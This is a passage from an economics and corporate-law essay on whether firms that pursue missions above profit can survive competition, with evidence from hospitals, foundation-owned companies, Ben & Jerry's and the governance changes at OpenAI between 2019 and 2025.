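Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, called this behaviour "spiteful" and used it to show that Friedman's conjecture is not true in general. A spiteful firm lowers its own chance of survival, but lowers its competitors' chances further. This works only if the firm has market power, meaning that its decisions affect the price. A farmer who grows 50% more wheat loses money without hurting the neighbours, because one farm's harvest doesn't affect the price.

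The sacrifice may also prove profitable. If the rival closes, the surviving firm can keep making 45 units and sell them at $55 each, earning $2,025 before rent. If the rival instead cuts its output to 22.5 units, its most profitable response, the price rises to $32.50 and the larger firm earns $1,012.50, more than the $900 it started with. A patient profit maximiser might therefore do what the spiteful firm did.

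Copying can spread the behaviour without any firm closing. Vega-Redondo (1997) analysed firms that imitate whichever competitor earned the most in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*. In the example, the firm making 30 units sees that the one making 45 earned more, and copies it. Total output rises to 90, the price falls to $10, and both firms earn nothing. If one of them then goes back to 30 units, its profit rises from zero to $450, but the other's rises to $675, so a firm that copies the top earner won't copy the cut. The firms end up with the price and output of a perfectly competitive market, though there are only two of them and neither is maximising its profit.

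Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, showed that in theory even the slightest difference in firms' costs breaks this result. In their experiments, however, the competitive outcome still predicted what people did. That outcome may not last. In a much longer experiment by Daniel Friedman (not Milton), Huck and colleagues, players at first tended to imitate, but over hundreds of rounds they learned to restrict output and share higher profits.

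Schaffer's argument applies only to missions that make life harder for competitors. A drug company that wants to reach as many patients as possible will produce more and charge less, which weakens its rival, like the firm making 45 units. Elhauge's timber company produces less when it leaves a forest standing. If one of the two firms cuts its output from 30 units to 15, the price rises to $55. The firm loses $225 in profit and earns $675, just as it did when it made 45 units, but its rival now earns $1,350 and has an incentive to expand.

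### Why a profit maximiser may run out of money

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, modelled firms that do not compete for customers. They proved that a firm that maximises profit is certain to fail eventually, while some firms that do not maximise profit may survive forever.

In Dutta and Radner's model, each firm has a reserve of money that rises and falls with its unpredictable earnings. Its manager decides how much to pay out to investors, and the firm fails if the reserve reaches zero. They define profit as the total the firm can expect to pay out over its life, with later payments discounted. An extra dollar in the reserve makes failure less likely, but this benefit shrinks as the reserve grows, and above some level investors would rather have the dollar now. A profit-maximising manager therefore pays out everything above that level.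 Because the reserve never grows past it, a long enough run of losses will eventually use up the reserve, and the firm will fail.

A more cautious manager can let the reserve keep growing. In the simplest version of the model, a firm earns *m* a year on average, with variance *s*, and pays out a steady *w*. If it starts with a reserve of *y* and *w* is less than *m*, its chance of never failing is

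1 − e^(−2(*m* − *w*)*y* ÷ *s*)

Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 billion, and starts with a $10 billion reserve. If it pays out $600 million a year, it has an 86% chance of surviving forever. At $800 million the chance is 63%, and at $1 billion it is zero.

The formula treats a dividend and a gift to charity the same. The example company pays out everything it earns, so it would face the same risk if it dropped the mission and gave shareholders that money too. But if it paid dividends of $600 million and then added a $200 million mission, its chance of lasting forever would fall from 86% to 63%. The firms that survive in this model are those that retain their earnings, and they may have no public purpose. The oil companies that Jensen criticised for keeping too much cash would have a good chance of surviving.

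A cautious firm must first persuade someone to fund it. Dutta and Radner assume that some projects are better than others and that competitors can't copy the best ones instantly. If investors require 10% and a project could earn 14%, its founder can offer them 10% and use the rest to build up the firm's reserve. Only the worst projects that get funding could earn no more than investors require. If anyone could copy the best project immediately and without limit, investors would never fund a founder who did not maximise profit, and the usual argument that competition eliminates such firms would hold.

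The model leaves out takeovers, although a company with a large and growing pile of cash is an obvious target. Dutta and Radner accept that the threat of a bid might limit hoarding, but don't expect it to stop hoarding if takeovers are expensive. The model also assumes that nobody rescues a firm that runs out of money. Dutta and Radner argue that this matters little if each rescue costs more than the last, because investors will eventually refuse. A bigger weakness in applying the model to real companies is that profit maximisers may take a very long time to fail. One with a 1% chance of failing each year lasts a century on average. The result refutes the claim that selection must favour profit maximisers, but it gives little reason to expect them to disappear from any actual industry.

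### Which firms survive in practice

In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson studied what predicts whether a factory survives. Most earlier research measured a factory's productivity by the value of its sales, which combines quantity and price. A bakery may have higher sales per worker because it bakes more loaves or because it charges more for each one. Foster and colleagues used American census data on simple products such as bread, concrete and cardboard boxes, for which they could separate quantities from prices.

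Factories were more likely to survive if they produced more from the same inputs or if customers were willing to pay more for their products, and differences in demand mattered most. Selection therefore seems to favour profitable factories, as both Alchian and Friedman would expect, but a factory may be profitable because it is near its customers or has a good reputation. Such a factory can waste some money, or give some away, and still outlast a more efficient competitor that faces weaker demand. The study had no data on managers' aims, so it can't show whether the survivors were trying to maximise profit.

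Competition also leaves large differences in productivity between firms. Syverson's *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a factory near the top for productivity produces almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. If markets quickly removed every firm that fell short of the maximum, the gap would be much smaller. The example company's mission takes 20% of its profit, and probably a much smaller fraction of its sales, so it could easily be less of a handicap than old machines or a bad location.

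Selection sometimes even removes the wrong firms. *Economic Darwinism During Recessions* (2007) cites research by Nishimura and two co-authors, who used data on Japanese firms between 1994 and 1998 to test whether selection still works in a severe recession. They found that some relatively efficient firms closed during the banking crisis of 1996 and 1997 while less efficient ones survived. When banks are in trouble, a firm's access to credit can apparently matter more than its efficiency.

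### Nonprofit hospitals and their for-profit competitors

American hospitals offer a more direct test, because some have shareholders and the law bars others from distributing profits. Nearly three-fifths of community hospitals are private nonprofits, about a quarter are for-profit, and state and local governments own the rest. Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals have competed for the same patients, doctors and insurers for decades, and nonprofits still outnumber for-profits.

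Nonprofit hospitals have financial advantages over their for-profit competitors. They are generally exempt from income and property taxes, can accept tax-deductible gifts, and have no shareholders expecting a return. Friedman said a firm that did not maximise profit would need this kind of outside support, so the hospitals' survival is consistent with his argument. It also shows that such support can last for generations and sustain most of an industry.

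Some nonprofits use this freedom to provide services their competitors avoid. Jill Horwitz found in *Making Profits and Providing Care* (2005) that for-profit hospitals were the most likely to offer profitable services such as open-heart surgery. Nonprofits were more likely than for-profits to offer unprofitable services such as emergency psychiatric care, and government hospitals were the most likely to offer them.

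Competition still affects what nonprofits do. In *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (2002), Mark Duggan examined a Californian programme that made it more profitable to treat poor patients. He found that nonprofits responded more strongly to the money where for-profit hospitals had a larger share of the market. Nonprofits in those places may have had less money to spare, or they may have copied their competitors, as Alchian would have predicted. Either way, counting the surviving nonprofits would miss the effect, because a hospital can gradually behave more like a for-profit one while keeping its legal form.

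### Where competition is weak

If competition forces managers to pursue profit, other pressures should matter less in competitive industries. *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, by Giroud and Mueller, tested this using state laws meant to make hostile takeovers harder. After a law passed, operating performance dropped significantly at companies in industries with little competition, and hardly changed at companies in competitive ones. Giroud and Mueller also found that managers in the less competitive industries used their freedom to enjoy the "quiet life" that Bertrand and Mullainathan had described, letting wages and other costs rise.

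Critics of research on these laws, such as Catan and Kahan, would doubt that the laws reduced the threat of takeover. But Giroud and Mueller's *Corporate Governance, Product Market Competition, and Equity Prices* (2011) found a similar pattern without relying on the laws. It compared companies that gave shareholders strong rights with companies that gave them weak ones. Those with weak rights were less productive, made worse acquisitions and had lower value, but only in industries with weak competition. In those industries, activist hedge funds were also more likely to target companies with weak shareholder rights. Companies choose their own governance, so this comparison can't prove cause and effect, but the evidence is more convincing because two different methods gave similar results.

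*Corporate Purpose and Corporate Competition* (Roe, 2021) applies the same idea to companies that want to serve a wider purpose. Suppose a ton of steel requires $600 of raw material, $300 of labour and $100 to pay investors for the use of their capital, and competition keeps the price at $1,000. If one steelmaker takes on a social purpose that costs $50 a ton, it can't charge $1,050, because customers would buy elsewhere. It can't pay less for materials or labour either, because suppliers and workers would go elsewhere. If it pays investors $50 instead of $100, they won't fund its next mill. The firm may last until its equipment wears out, but it will shrink.

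A steelmaker with no competitors might charge $1,120. It can spend the same $50, pay everyone else in full and still have $70 of extra profit. Roe therefore thinks campaigns for corporate purpose are partly a struggle over who gets monopoly profits. The competitive steelmaker could keep spending on its purpose only if something made its rivals bear the same cost, as a tax would, or if the purpose attracted enough customers or motivated enough workers to pay for itself, in which case it would not be mission spending.

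A nonprofit steelmaker would be in between. If donors had paid for its mill and wanted nothing back, it could sell at $1,000, spend $50 a ton on its purpose and put the other $50 toward replacing equipment. It could continue as long as the equipment lasted and the reserve was large enough, unless it needed to expand faster than donors would fund.

The evidence Roe reviews mostly supports the argument. Wages at American banks fell after deregulation exposed the banks to more competition, which suggests that they had been sharing monopoly profits with their staff. Investors who pressed companies on environmental and social issues succeeded more often when the company had a larger market share. Much of this research can't separate cause from effect, since treating workers well might help a company become profitable. One study partly avoids this problem by looking at the internet boom of the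 late 1990s, when raising money unexpectedly became easier. It found that companies with fewer financial constraints spent more on social responsibility.

Other studies suggest the opposite. When the United States cut tariffs and foreign competition increased, some American producers did more for social causes to stand out from their foreign rivals. Roe argues that companies spend on social causes to win customers where competition is strong and to satisfy campaigners where it is weak. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute with general ratings of social responsibility, because they count both kinds of spending and only the second gives up profit.

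Roe also cites estimates that American companies' average markup rose from 21% above the cost of making one more unit in 1980 to 61% in recent years. If these estimates are right, more companies can now afford to pursue an unprofitable purpose. Some economists reply that companies now spend more on research, software and other upfront costs, so a high markup needn't mean a high profit. Others attribute the larger profits to contests in which one company wins most of the market because it has the best product or the largest network. Roe argues that the winner of such a contest has the same freedom as any other monopolist. But it gains that freedom only after winning, and companies that are still competing, such as AI developers, may feel they can't give anything up.

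Even a monopolist faces pressure from its shareholders. At a 10% discount rate, the extra $120 a year on each ton of annual output adds $1,200 to the steelmaker's value, and committing $50 of that $120 to a social purpose each year reduces the value by $500. Roe accepts this, but points out that if a company commits to a social purpose while still building its market power, its share price may never have included the full $1,200. Its shareholders would then have suffered no loss, but bidders and activists could still gain by ending the spending, unless someone such as a charitable foundation controlled the votes.

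## What do companies do when they are shielded from these pressures?

If someone who supports a company's mission spending controls the votes, a bidder or an activist can't end that spending. These companies offer a test of how much outside pressure matters. If managers put profit first because they fear losing their jobs, managers without that fear should behave differently.

A controlling foundation or extra votes for founders protect a company's directors from removal, while PBC status permits directors to pursue ends other than profit. A company can have either without the other. If the example company were a listed PBC with one vote per share, its directors could lawfully spend the $200 million, but an activist could still persuade shareholders to replace them.

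### Founders who keep the votes

Many technology companies have dual-class shares, which carry equal claims on profit but unequal votes. Suppose the example company's founder owns 30 million shares with ten votes each, and the public owns 70 million with one vote each. The founder has 81% of the votes. If the founder then sells 20 million shares, which normally become one-vote shares when they change hands, the remaining 10 million still carry 53%. But the founder's part of the mission's $2 billion cost drops from $600 million to $200 million. Founders who sell shares but keep control therefore lose less money when the company gives up profit, whether for a cause or for the founder's own benefit.

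Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely studied American companies from 1971 to 2015 in *Sticking Around Too Long?* (2019). Young dual-class companies traded at a premium and were at least as efficient as young companies with equal votes. As they aged, their valuations declined, and they fell behind in profit margins, innovation and output per worker. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste also found that dual-class companies start with higher valuations than similar companies and tend to lose this advantage within about a decade.

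This suggests that pressure from shareholders does affect older companies, but the decline doesn't seem to come from spending on a mission. In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie found that at companies with a wider gap between insiders' voting power and their financial stake, chief executives earned more and made more acquisitions that cost shareholders money. None of these studies measured spending on public purposes. Companies also choose their own share structures, so some of the differences may come from the kind of founder who insists on control.

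Founders with voting control may still respond to investors. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, whose virtual reality division lost $13.7 billion in 2022. That autumn, as Meta's shares fell to about a quarter of their peak, an investment firm publicly urged him to cut staff and spending, and within weeks he cut 11,000 jobs. He owned about 13% of the company and paid many employees partly in shares, so the low share price hurt him without threatening his job. The virtual reality division still lost more the next year.

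### Companies controlled by foundations

A foundation can keep control of a company indefinitely, whereas founders eventually sell or die. Denmark has many industrial foundations, which are nonprofits that control a business and have no owners, such as those behind the brewer Carlsberg and the drug company Novo Nordisk. Nobody can take over such a foundation, so if managers needed the threat of a takeover to run a company well, these companies should do badly.

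Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose found in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004) that listed Danish companies shielded by foundation owners did no worse than others in share returns or accounting profit. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and three co-authors reported that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. Low borrowing probably helps them survive, much as large reserves do in Dutta and Radner's model. But founders may also be more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already strong.

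These companies also seem to be better employers. Børsting and Thomsen found in *Foundation Ownership, Reputation, and Labour* (2017) that the companies paid their staff better and kept them longer. Bertrand and Mullainathan also found higher wages at companies protected from takeovers, but those companies became less profitable.

Foundation-owned companies may stay profitable partly because some foundations behave like demanding shareholders. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found that companies performed better when the foundation kept some distance from them, for instance by having different people on the two boards. Foundation directors who don't help run the company may find it easier to judge its managers by their results.

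### Controllers that live on dividends

Foundations also have their own reasons to want profit. The Hershey Trust has about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey and uses its income to support a school. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, point out that the trustees would breach their duty to the school if they appointed directors who put other aims ahead of profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which supports medical research, hospitals and humanitarian work, also needs steady income from its company.

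A foundation that controls a company can act forcefully, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did in 2025. Novo Nordisk's shares had lost more than half their value in about a year as the company fell behind Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs. The company replaced its chief executive, and his successor announced about 9,000 job cuts. The foundation then pushed for faster change on the board, the chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chair took over as chair of the company. No hostile bidder or activist could have forced these changes, because the foundation holds about three-quarters of the votes.

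A controller that relies on dividends doesn't always want what other shareholders want. If a foundation owns 28% of the example company, the $200 million mission costs it $56 million a year in dividends. It would want to end a mission it didn't care about. But if the mission was the foundation's own cause, it would get $200 million of good work for $56 million, and other shareholders would pay the rest. One obstacle to using Hershey this way is that its directors owe all shareholders the same duties as directors of an ordinary Delaware company.

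Hershey has also given up financial gains for its home town. In 2002 the trustees announced a plan to sell the company, and its shares rose by a quarter. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to protect the local community, and the trustees dropped the plan. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008) that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. The trustees had wanted to diversify the school's investments, so political pressure overrode their financial aims.

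Bosch, the German engineering group, and Patagonia, the American clothing company, have no outside investors who bought shares on the stock market expecting a return, so there is no investor to campaign against a costly mission. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of Bosch's shares but does not control the company. A separate trust holds 93% of the votes, and the founder's descendants hold the rest. In 2022 Patagonia's owners gave all its voting shares to a trust and the other shares to a nonprofit. Spending on a mission does leave less money for the charities that receive the dividends.

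Both companies still have to compete. Bosch has patient owners, but it cannot charge more than customers will pay, and in September 2025 it announced 13,000 job cuts, mostly in Germany, to reduce costs in its car-parts business.

### Listed public benefit corporations

In February 2021 Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, became the first listed company to convert to a public benefit corporation (PBC). Its operating profit rose from $378 million in the year before the change to $691 million four years later, and was about a quarter of revenue in both years. Veeva has shown that a listed company can adopt the form and remain very profitable. But its stated benefits are to make its customers' industries more productive and to create good jobs, which a successful software company might do anyway. Its results are therefore weak evidence of whether PBC directors would give up profit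 for a mission that conflicted with it.

Laureate Education, which runs universities, listed its shares as a public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2017. Over the next few years it sold most of its institutions and paid much of the money to shareholders. Students may have been no worse off under the new owners, but PBC status didn't stop the company from breaking itself up.

Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that some lawyers call the form a "sweet pill" because it may let directors reject a higher bid from a buyer who won't support the mission. Cook's ruling on MPower supports this view. But a sweet pill does not dilute the stake of a bidder who buys shares on the market, as a poison pill does, and shareholders can still elect directors who favour a sale.

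### Why Ben & Jerry's sold itself

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and kept control through dual-class shares after the company went public in 1984. By 1999 the shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the company agreed to sell itself to Unilever, a consumer goods group, for about $326 million.

The founders have said that they didn't want to sell and that the law left the board little choice. Antony Page and Robert Katz disputed this in *The Truth About Ben & Jerry's* (2012), arguing that the board had the legal freedom and the defences to refuse. Vermont's statute supports their view, because since 1998 it had expressly let directors of public companies consider employees, communities and the benefits of staying independent. The directors may still have feared a lawsuit, and a weak share price made Unilever's offer hard for shareholders to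 turn down. Van den Hoek (2025) argues in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* that the decision to sell "sealed its fate".

Unilever agreed to an unusual arrangement in which Ben & Jerry's would have an 11-member board with nine independent directors. The independent directors chose their own successors, and only they could remove one another. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged harmful to the brand's integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations.

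Ben & Jerry's independent board and Unilever kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that the closure would have devastated the local economy. If so, the arrangement gave workers protection that almost none of the 110 sale agreements in Bebchuk and colleagues' study provided.

### The decision on Israel

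In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's independent directors, led by Anuradha Mittal, decided to stop sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement, but the board publicly disowned that statement. Israeli law bars companies from refusing customers because of where they live, so leaving the West Bank probably meant leaving Israel altogether.

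At least six American states told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the licensee sued. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, but Fried and Reiter acknowledge that it published disappointing results around the same time. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, who had urged Unilever to end the boycott, joined its board in July 2022. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement that September, but investors had also attacked him over a failed attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business. It is therefore unclear how much of the damage Ben & Jerry's caused.

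Unilever overruled Ben & Jerry's directors in June 2022 by giving the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The directors sued and settled that December. Unilever promised to provide $5 million for human rights groups, subject to its reasonable consent, and to buy from Palestinian almond farmers. In 2024, the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking their statements on Gaza and breaking the settlement.

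Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025, keeping just under 20%. During the separation, Magnum imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit on Ben & Jerry's independent directors, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Van den Hoek had found the board's protections "surprisingly resilient" months earlier.

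The courts have given the directors limited help. On 21 August 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth, according to *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (Claims Journal, 2026). He let them challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue missed payments on their own behalf, but held that their powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, 2026). Directors who have authority over a company's mission but can't sue in the company's name are in a weak position when its owner ignores them.

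Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and said it planned to replace its charitable foundation (Wells-Spackman, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*, 2026). Cohen says the appointments were improper, while the company says they follow the merger agreement. On 4 September Magnum filed counterclaims accusing Mittal of breaching her duties, including by directing about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). Mittal's lawyer called this an attempt to intimidate her, and she is separately suing for defamation. The court has not ruled on the allegations.

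### Can mission guardians do too much?

Fried and Reiter use "mission guardians" to mean people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They use Ben & Jerry's to argue that guardians may do too much as well as too little. Critics usually expect them to do too little, because the company needs investors' money and because founders and employees with shares want profit. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen. They argue that guardians may also do too much because nobody can measure success at an open-ended mission well enough to reward them for it, and if investors can't dismiss them, little restrains them from acting on bad judgement. Guardians may then harm investors and defeat their own aim, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

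The directors of Ben & Jerry's tried to end a licensee's sales, but the attempt left the licensee with a permanent right to continue them. Fried and Reiter's other example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 and took him back within days. Anthropic is the only other company they find that combines such guardians with investors, and a large enough majority of its shareholders can remove the guardians' powers.

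The failures at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI show that guardians can do damage, but not how often they do. Fried and Reiter reasonably exclude Hershey and Novo Nordisk, where guardians and outside investors have no sharp conflict, and Bosch, which has no outside investors, but this leaves them with very few cases. The guardians at Ben & Jerry's worked with Unilever for 21 years before their public break, and OpenAI had combined guardians with investors for four years. Two failures in 25 years of combined experience are too few to show whether guardians do more damage than ordinary directors, who also make disastrous decisions.

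It is also debatable whether Ben & Jerry's directors defeated their own aim. Sales would have continued if the directors had done nothing, and the settlement won money for Palestinian farmers, but the licensee's permanent rights left the directors with less influence over those sales than before. Fried and Reiter also argue that the decision fell outside the company's historical mission, which concerned issues like sustainable farming and was supposed to be nonpartisan, but the directors saw it as a matter of the company's values.

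Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, but he doesn't say which dispute or which side hired him. The paper also takes several facts from Unilever's court filings. Both are reasons for caution about the paper's account of the directors' motives, though neither refutes its argument.

The two cases also fit the view that guardians have too little power. Ben & Jerry's directors could announce a boycott, but Unilever controlled the staff, the money and, in practice, the Israeli rights. Fried and Reiter would let a large majority of investors dismiss guardians, and they accept that this makes guardians more likely to do too little. Founders who worry more about that danger could follow Patagonia's founder and never sell shares to outside investors, provided the company can grow without their money.

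## How did the need for capital change OpenAI?

OpenAI's founders set out to develop advanced AI without investors, but within four years they decided they couldn't afford to. OpenAI made two big changes to its structure, in 2019 and 2025, both because it needed to raise more money.

### From donations to capped profits

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its backers pledged $1 billion in donations, but much of the money never arrived. OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

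In March 2019 OpenAI announced that it needed to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and it created a "capped-profit" company to raise the money. The company could sell stakes to investors and give them to employees, but it limited what each holder could earn. According to *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026), the first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

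The nonprofit's board controlled the new company, and most board members had to have no financial stake in the company. OpenAI told investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", as the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) recounts.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had reportedly committed more than $13 billion by 2024. It got no board seat, and its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Much of the investment was probably credits for using Microsoft's computers, which made Microsoft OpenAI's main supplier as well as its largest investor.

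### Five days in November 2023

By late 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Chief executive Altman, chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley did not. The directors chose their own successors, and no investor could vote them out. Any four of them could legally dismiss the chief executive.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors removed Altman as chief executive. They said in a statement that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

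Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Some investors pulled out of a planned purchase of employees' shares, and some considered writing down their own stakes to zero. On Sunday night the directors appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman to lead a new AI team, and assured OpenAI's employees that it had jobs for all of them. Roughly 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

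Microsoft had the computers and a licence to the technology, so it could have continued much of the work with OpenAI's staff. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. The directors could have kept legal control of OpenAI, but OpenAI would have had almost no employees. Five days after dismissing Altman, they agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted against him left the board.

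These events are weak evidence that investors will overrule a board that puts safety first, though people often cite them as proof. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and concluded in March 2024 that it followed a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. The events do show that directors with undisputed legal power couldn't use it against the people who supplied the company's labour, computing and money.

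### Did employees act to protect their shares?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI's founders guarded against the wrong people. They took power away from shareholders but gave large financial stakes to employees and Microsoft, whose labour and computers the company depended on. The article calls these groups "superstakeholders". An ordinary shareholder who dislikes the board's decision can only complain or sell, while superstakeholders can stop the company from working. The title refers to Hart and Zingales's "amoral drift", in which takeover bids push listed companies away from social aims. OpenAI had no listed shares to bid for, but the article argues that its employees and Microsoft could push it the same way.

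OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake. The share sale eventually went ahead in February 2024 and valued the company at $80 billion, compared with $29 billion a year earlier. Shares worth $1 million at the earlier price were worth about $2.8 million at the new one. Employees had had few chances to sell their shares, and in November 2023 it looked as if the board's decision might prevent this sale.

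However, the employees may have rebelled for reasons other than money. Many admired Altman, and the directors had barely explained his dismissal. The employees' letter also accused the directors of telling executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Employees without shares might have rebelled against that too. In 2014, workers at the American supermarket chain Market Basket, who did not own the company, disrupted its business for weeks until a chief executive they liked returned.

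Comparing employees with large and small stakes might help separate financial motives from others, but about nine in ten employees signed the letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, so there were few refusals to compare. The threat is also hard to explain by share value alone, because carrying it out would have made their OpenAI shares close to worthless. It made financial sense if they expected the board to give in or Microsoft to make up the loss.

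The pending sale probably explains some of the urgency, and the near-unanimity was probably due in part to how poorly the board justified its decision. A board that dismissed a chief executive for hiding a serious danger, and published the evidence, might keep more of its staff, but it would still be asking them to risk a great deal of money.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers ways to reduce that conflict. A company could give employees more shares if it meets safety goals, but some dangers may appear only long after the shares have vested.

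Another proposal is a bond that the company repays only if it abandons its mission. Suppose the example company had raised $2 billion this way. Ending the mission spending would add $2 billion to its value, but the company would then owe $2 billion, so its shareholders would gain nothing. The company could also use the money to pay staff in cash instead of shares. The bond would be hard to sell because buyers get nothing back as long as the mission continues. They would in effect be donating, and OpenAI had already found that donors wouldn't give enough.

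### Why directors who care about safety may still give in

Weiss explains how investors can influence safety decisions even if directors have full legal control and no interest in money. Suppose a start-up's new product would be worth 5 to society as it is, or 15 with a safety feature that makes it somewhat less profitable. The start-up has almost run out of cash, and its only investor will provide more only if it releases the product immediately. If the directors refuse, the company closes and the product is worth nothing. They therefore release it without the feature, because 5 is better than 0, and the investor's pressure leaves society 10 worse off than if the feature had been included.

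Now suppose the product would do 5 units of harm without the feature and 5 units of good with it. The directors would rather let the company close than release the harmful version, so society gets 0 instead of 5. The pressure changes the outcome unless the product would be harmful even with the feature, in which case the directors would never have released it.

Directors who give in to the pressure may therefore be sincere. Directors who refused every compromise on safety would not give in, but in the first case they would close the company and deprive society of a useful product.

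The argument depends on whether directors believe the threat. An investor that forces a company to close loses its own stake, and another may be willing to fund the company instead. Weiss replies that a refusal by an existing investor can scare others away. OpenAI has usually had many willing investors, but competition among them doesn't help if they all make the same demands.

Weiss also doubts that OpenAI's profit caps did much to protect its mission. Deals involving corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023, and such investors often want early access to technology or new customers more than a financial return. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11% put financial aims first. A cap on Microsoft's earnings from its stake in OpenAI did not limit what Microsoft could earn by selling computing power to OpenAI. Weiss adds that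 a cap can discourage caution, since investors who can't share in very large future gains have less reason to accept lower profits now for a safer product.

Weiss also objects that well-meaning independent directors may know less about the technology than the founders do. They may miss a danger, or block a safe product because they don't trust the founders' assurances. This is a reason to give such directors expert staff, but a weak argument for leaving the decision to people who profit from a release.

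### Money that depended on a new structure

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's restructuring effort to Altman's dismissal and return. Investors had just seen how little their legal rights protected them, and OpenAI needed far more of their money.

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Reuters reported that the funding depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the profit cap within two years. That December OpenAI proposed turning the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC). The nonprofit would have received shares in the company but lost control of it.

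In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, at a valuation of $300 billion. SoftBank said the round would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring by the end of the year. Missing the deadline could therefore have cost OpenAI $20 billion, almost 150 times the total donors had ever given it. The deal was a form of staged financing, with a change in the company's constitution as the milestone.

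Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and now ran a rival, xAI. In February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The nonprofit's board, unlike Twitter's, had no shareholders to satisfy, and it rejected the offer. The bid still complicated OpenAI's plan for the nonprofit to exchange control for shares. State officials had to judge whether the nonprofit would get enough in return, and they now had a cash offer for comparison. Musk's lawyers told a court that he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI halted the conversion.

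Musk was also suing OpenAI, alleging that it had betrayed its nonprofit mission by working with Microsoft to make money from its technology. The case went to trial in 2026, and the verdict in May left the new structure in place.

Former employees, AI researchers and others urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, to stop the conversion. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, but it still planned to remove the profit caps. The investors accepted this compromise, which gave them larger cash-flow rights and left the nonprofit with the main control rights.

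### The October 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

Altman has said he owns no shares in OpenAI, and he received none in the recapitalisation. He therefore lacks the direct financial incentive that most chief executives get from being paid in shares, although he has invested in other companies that do business with OpenAI, such as Reddit.

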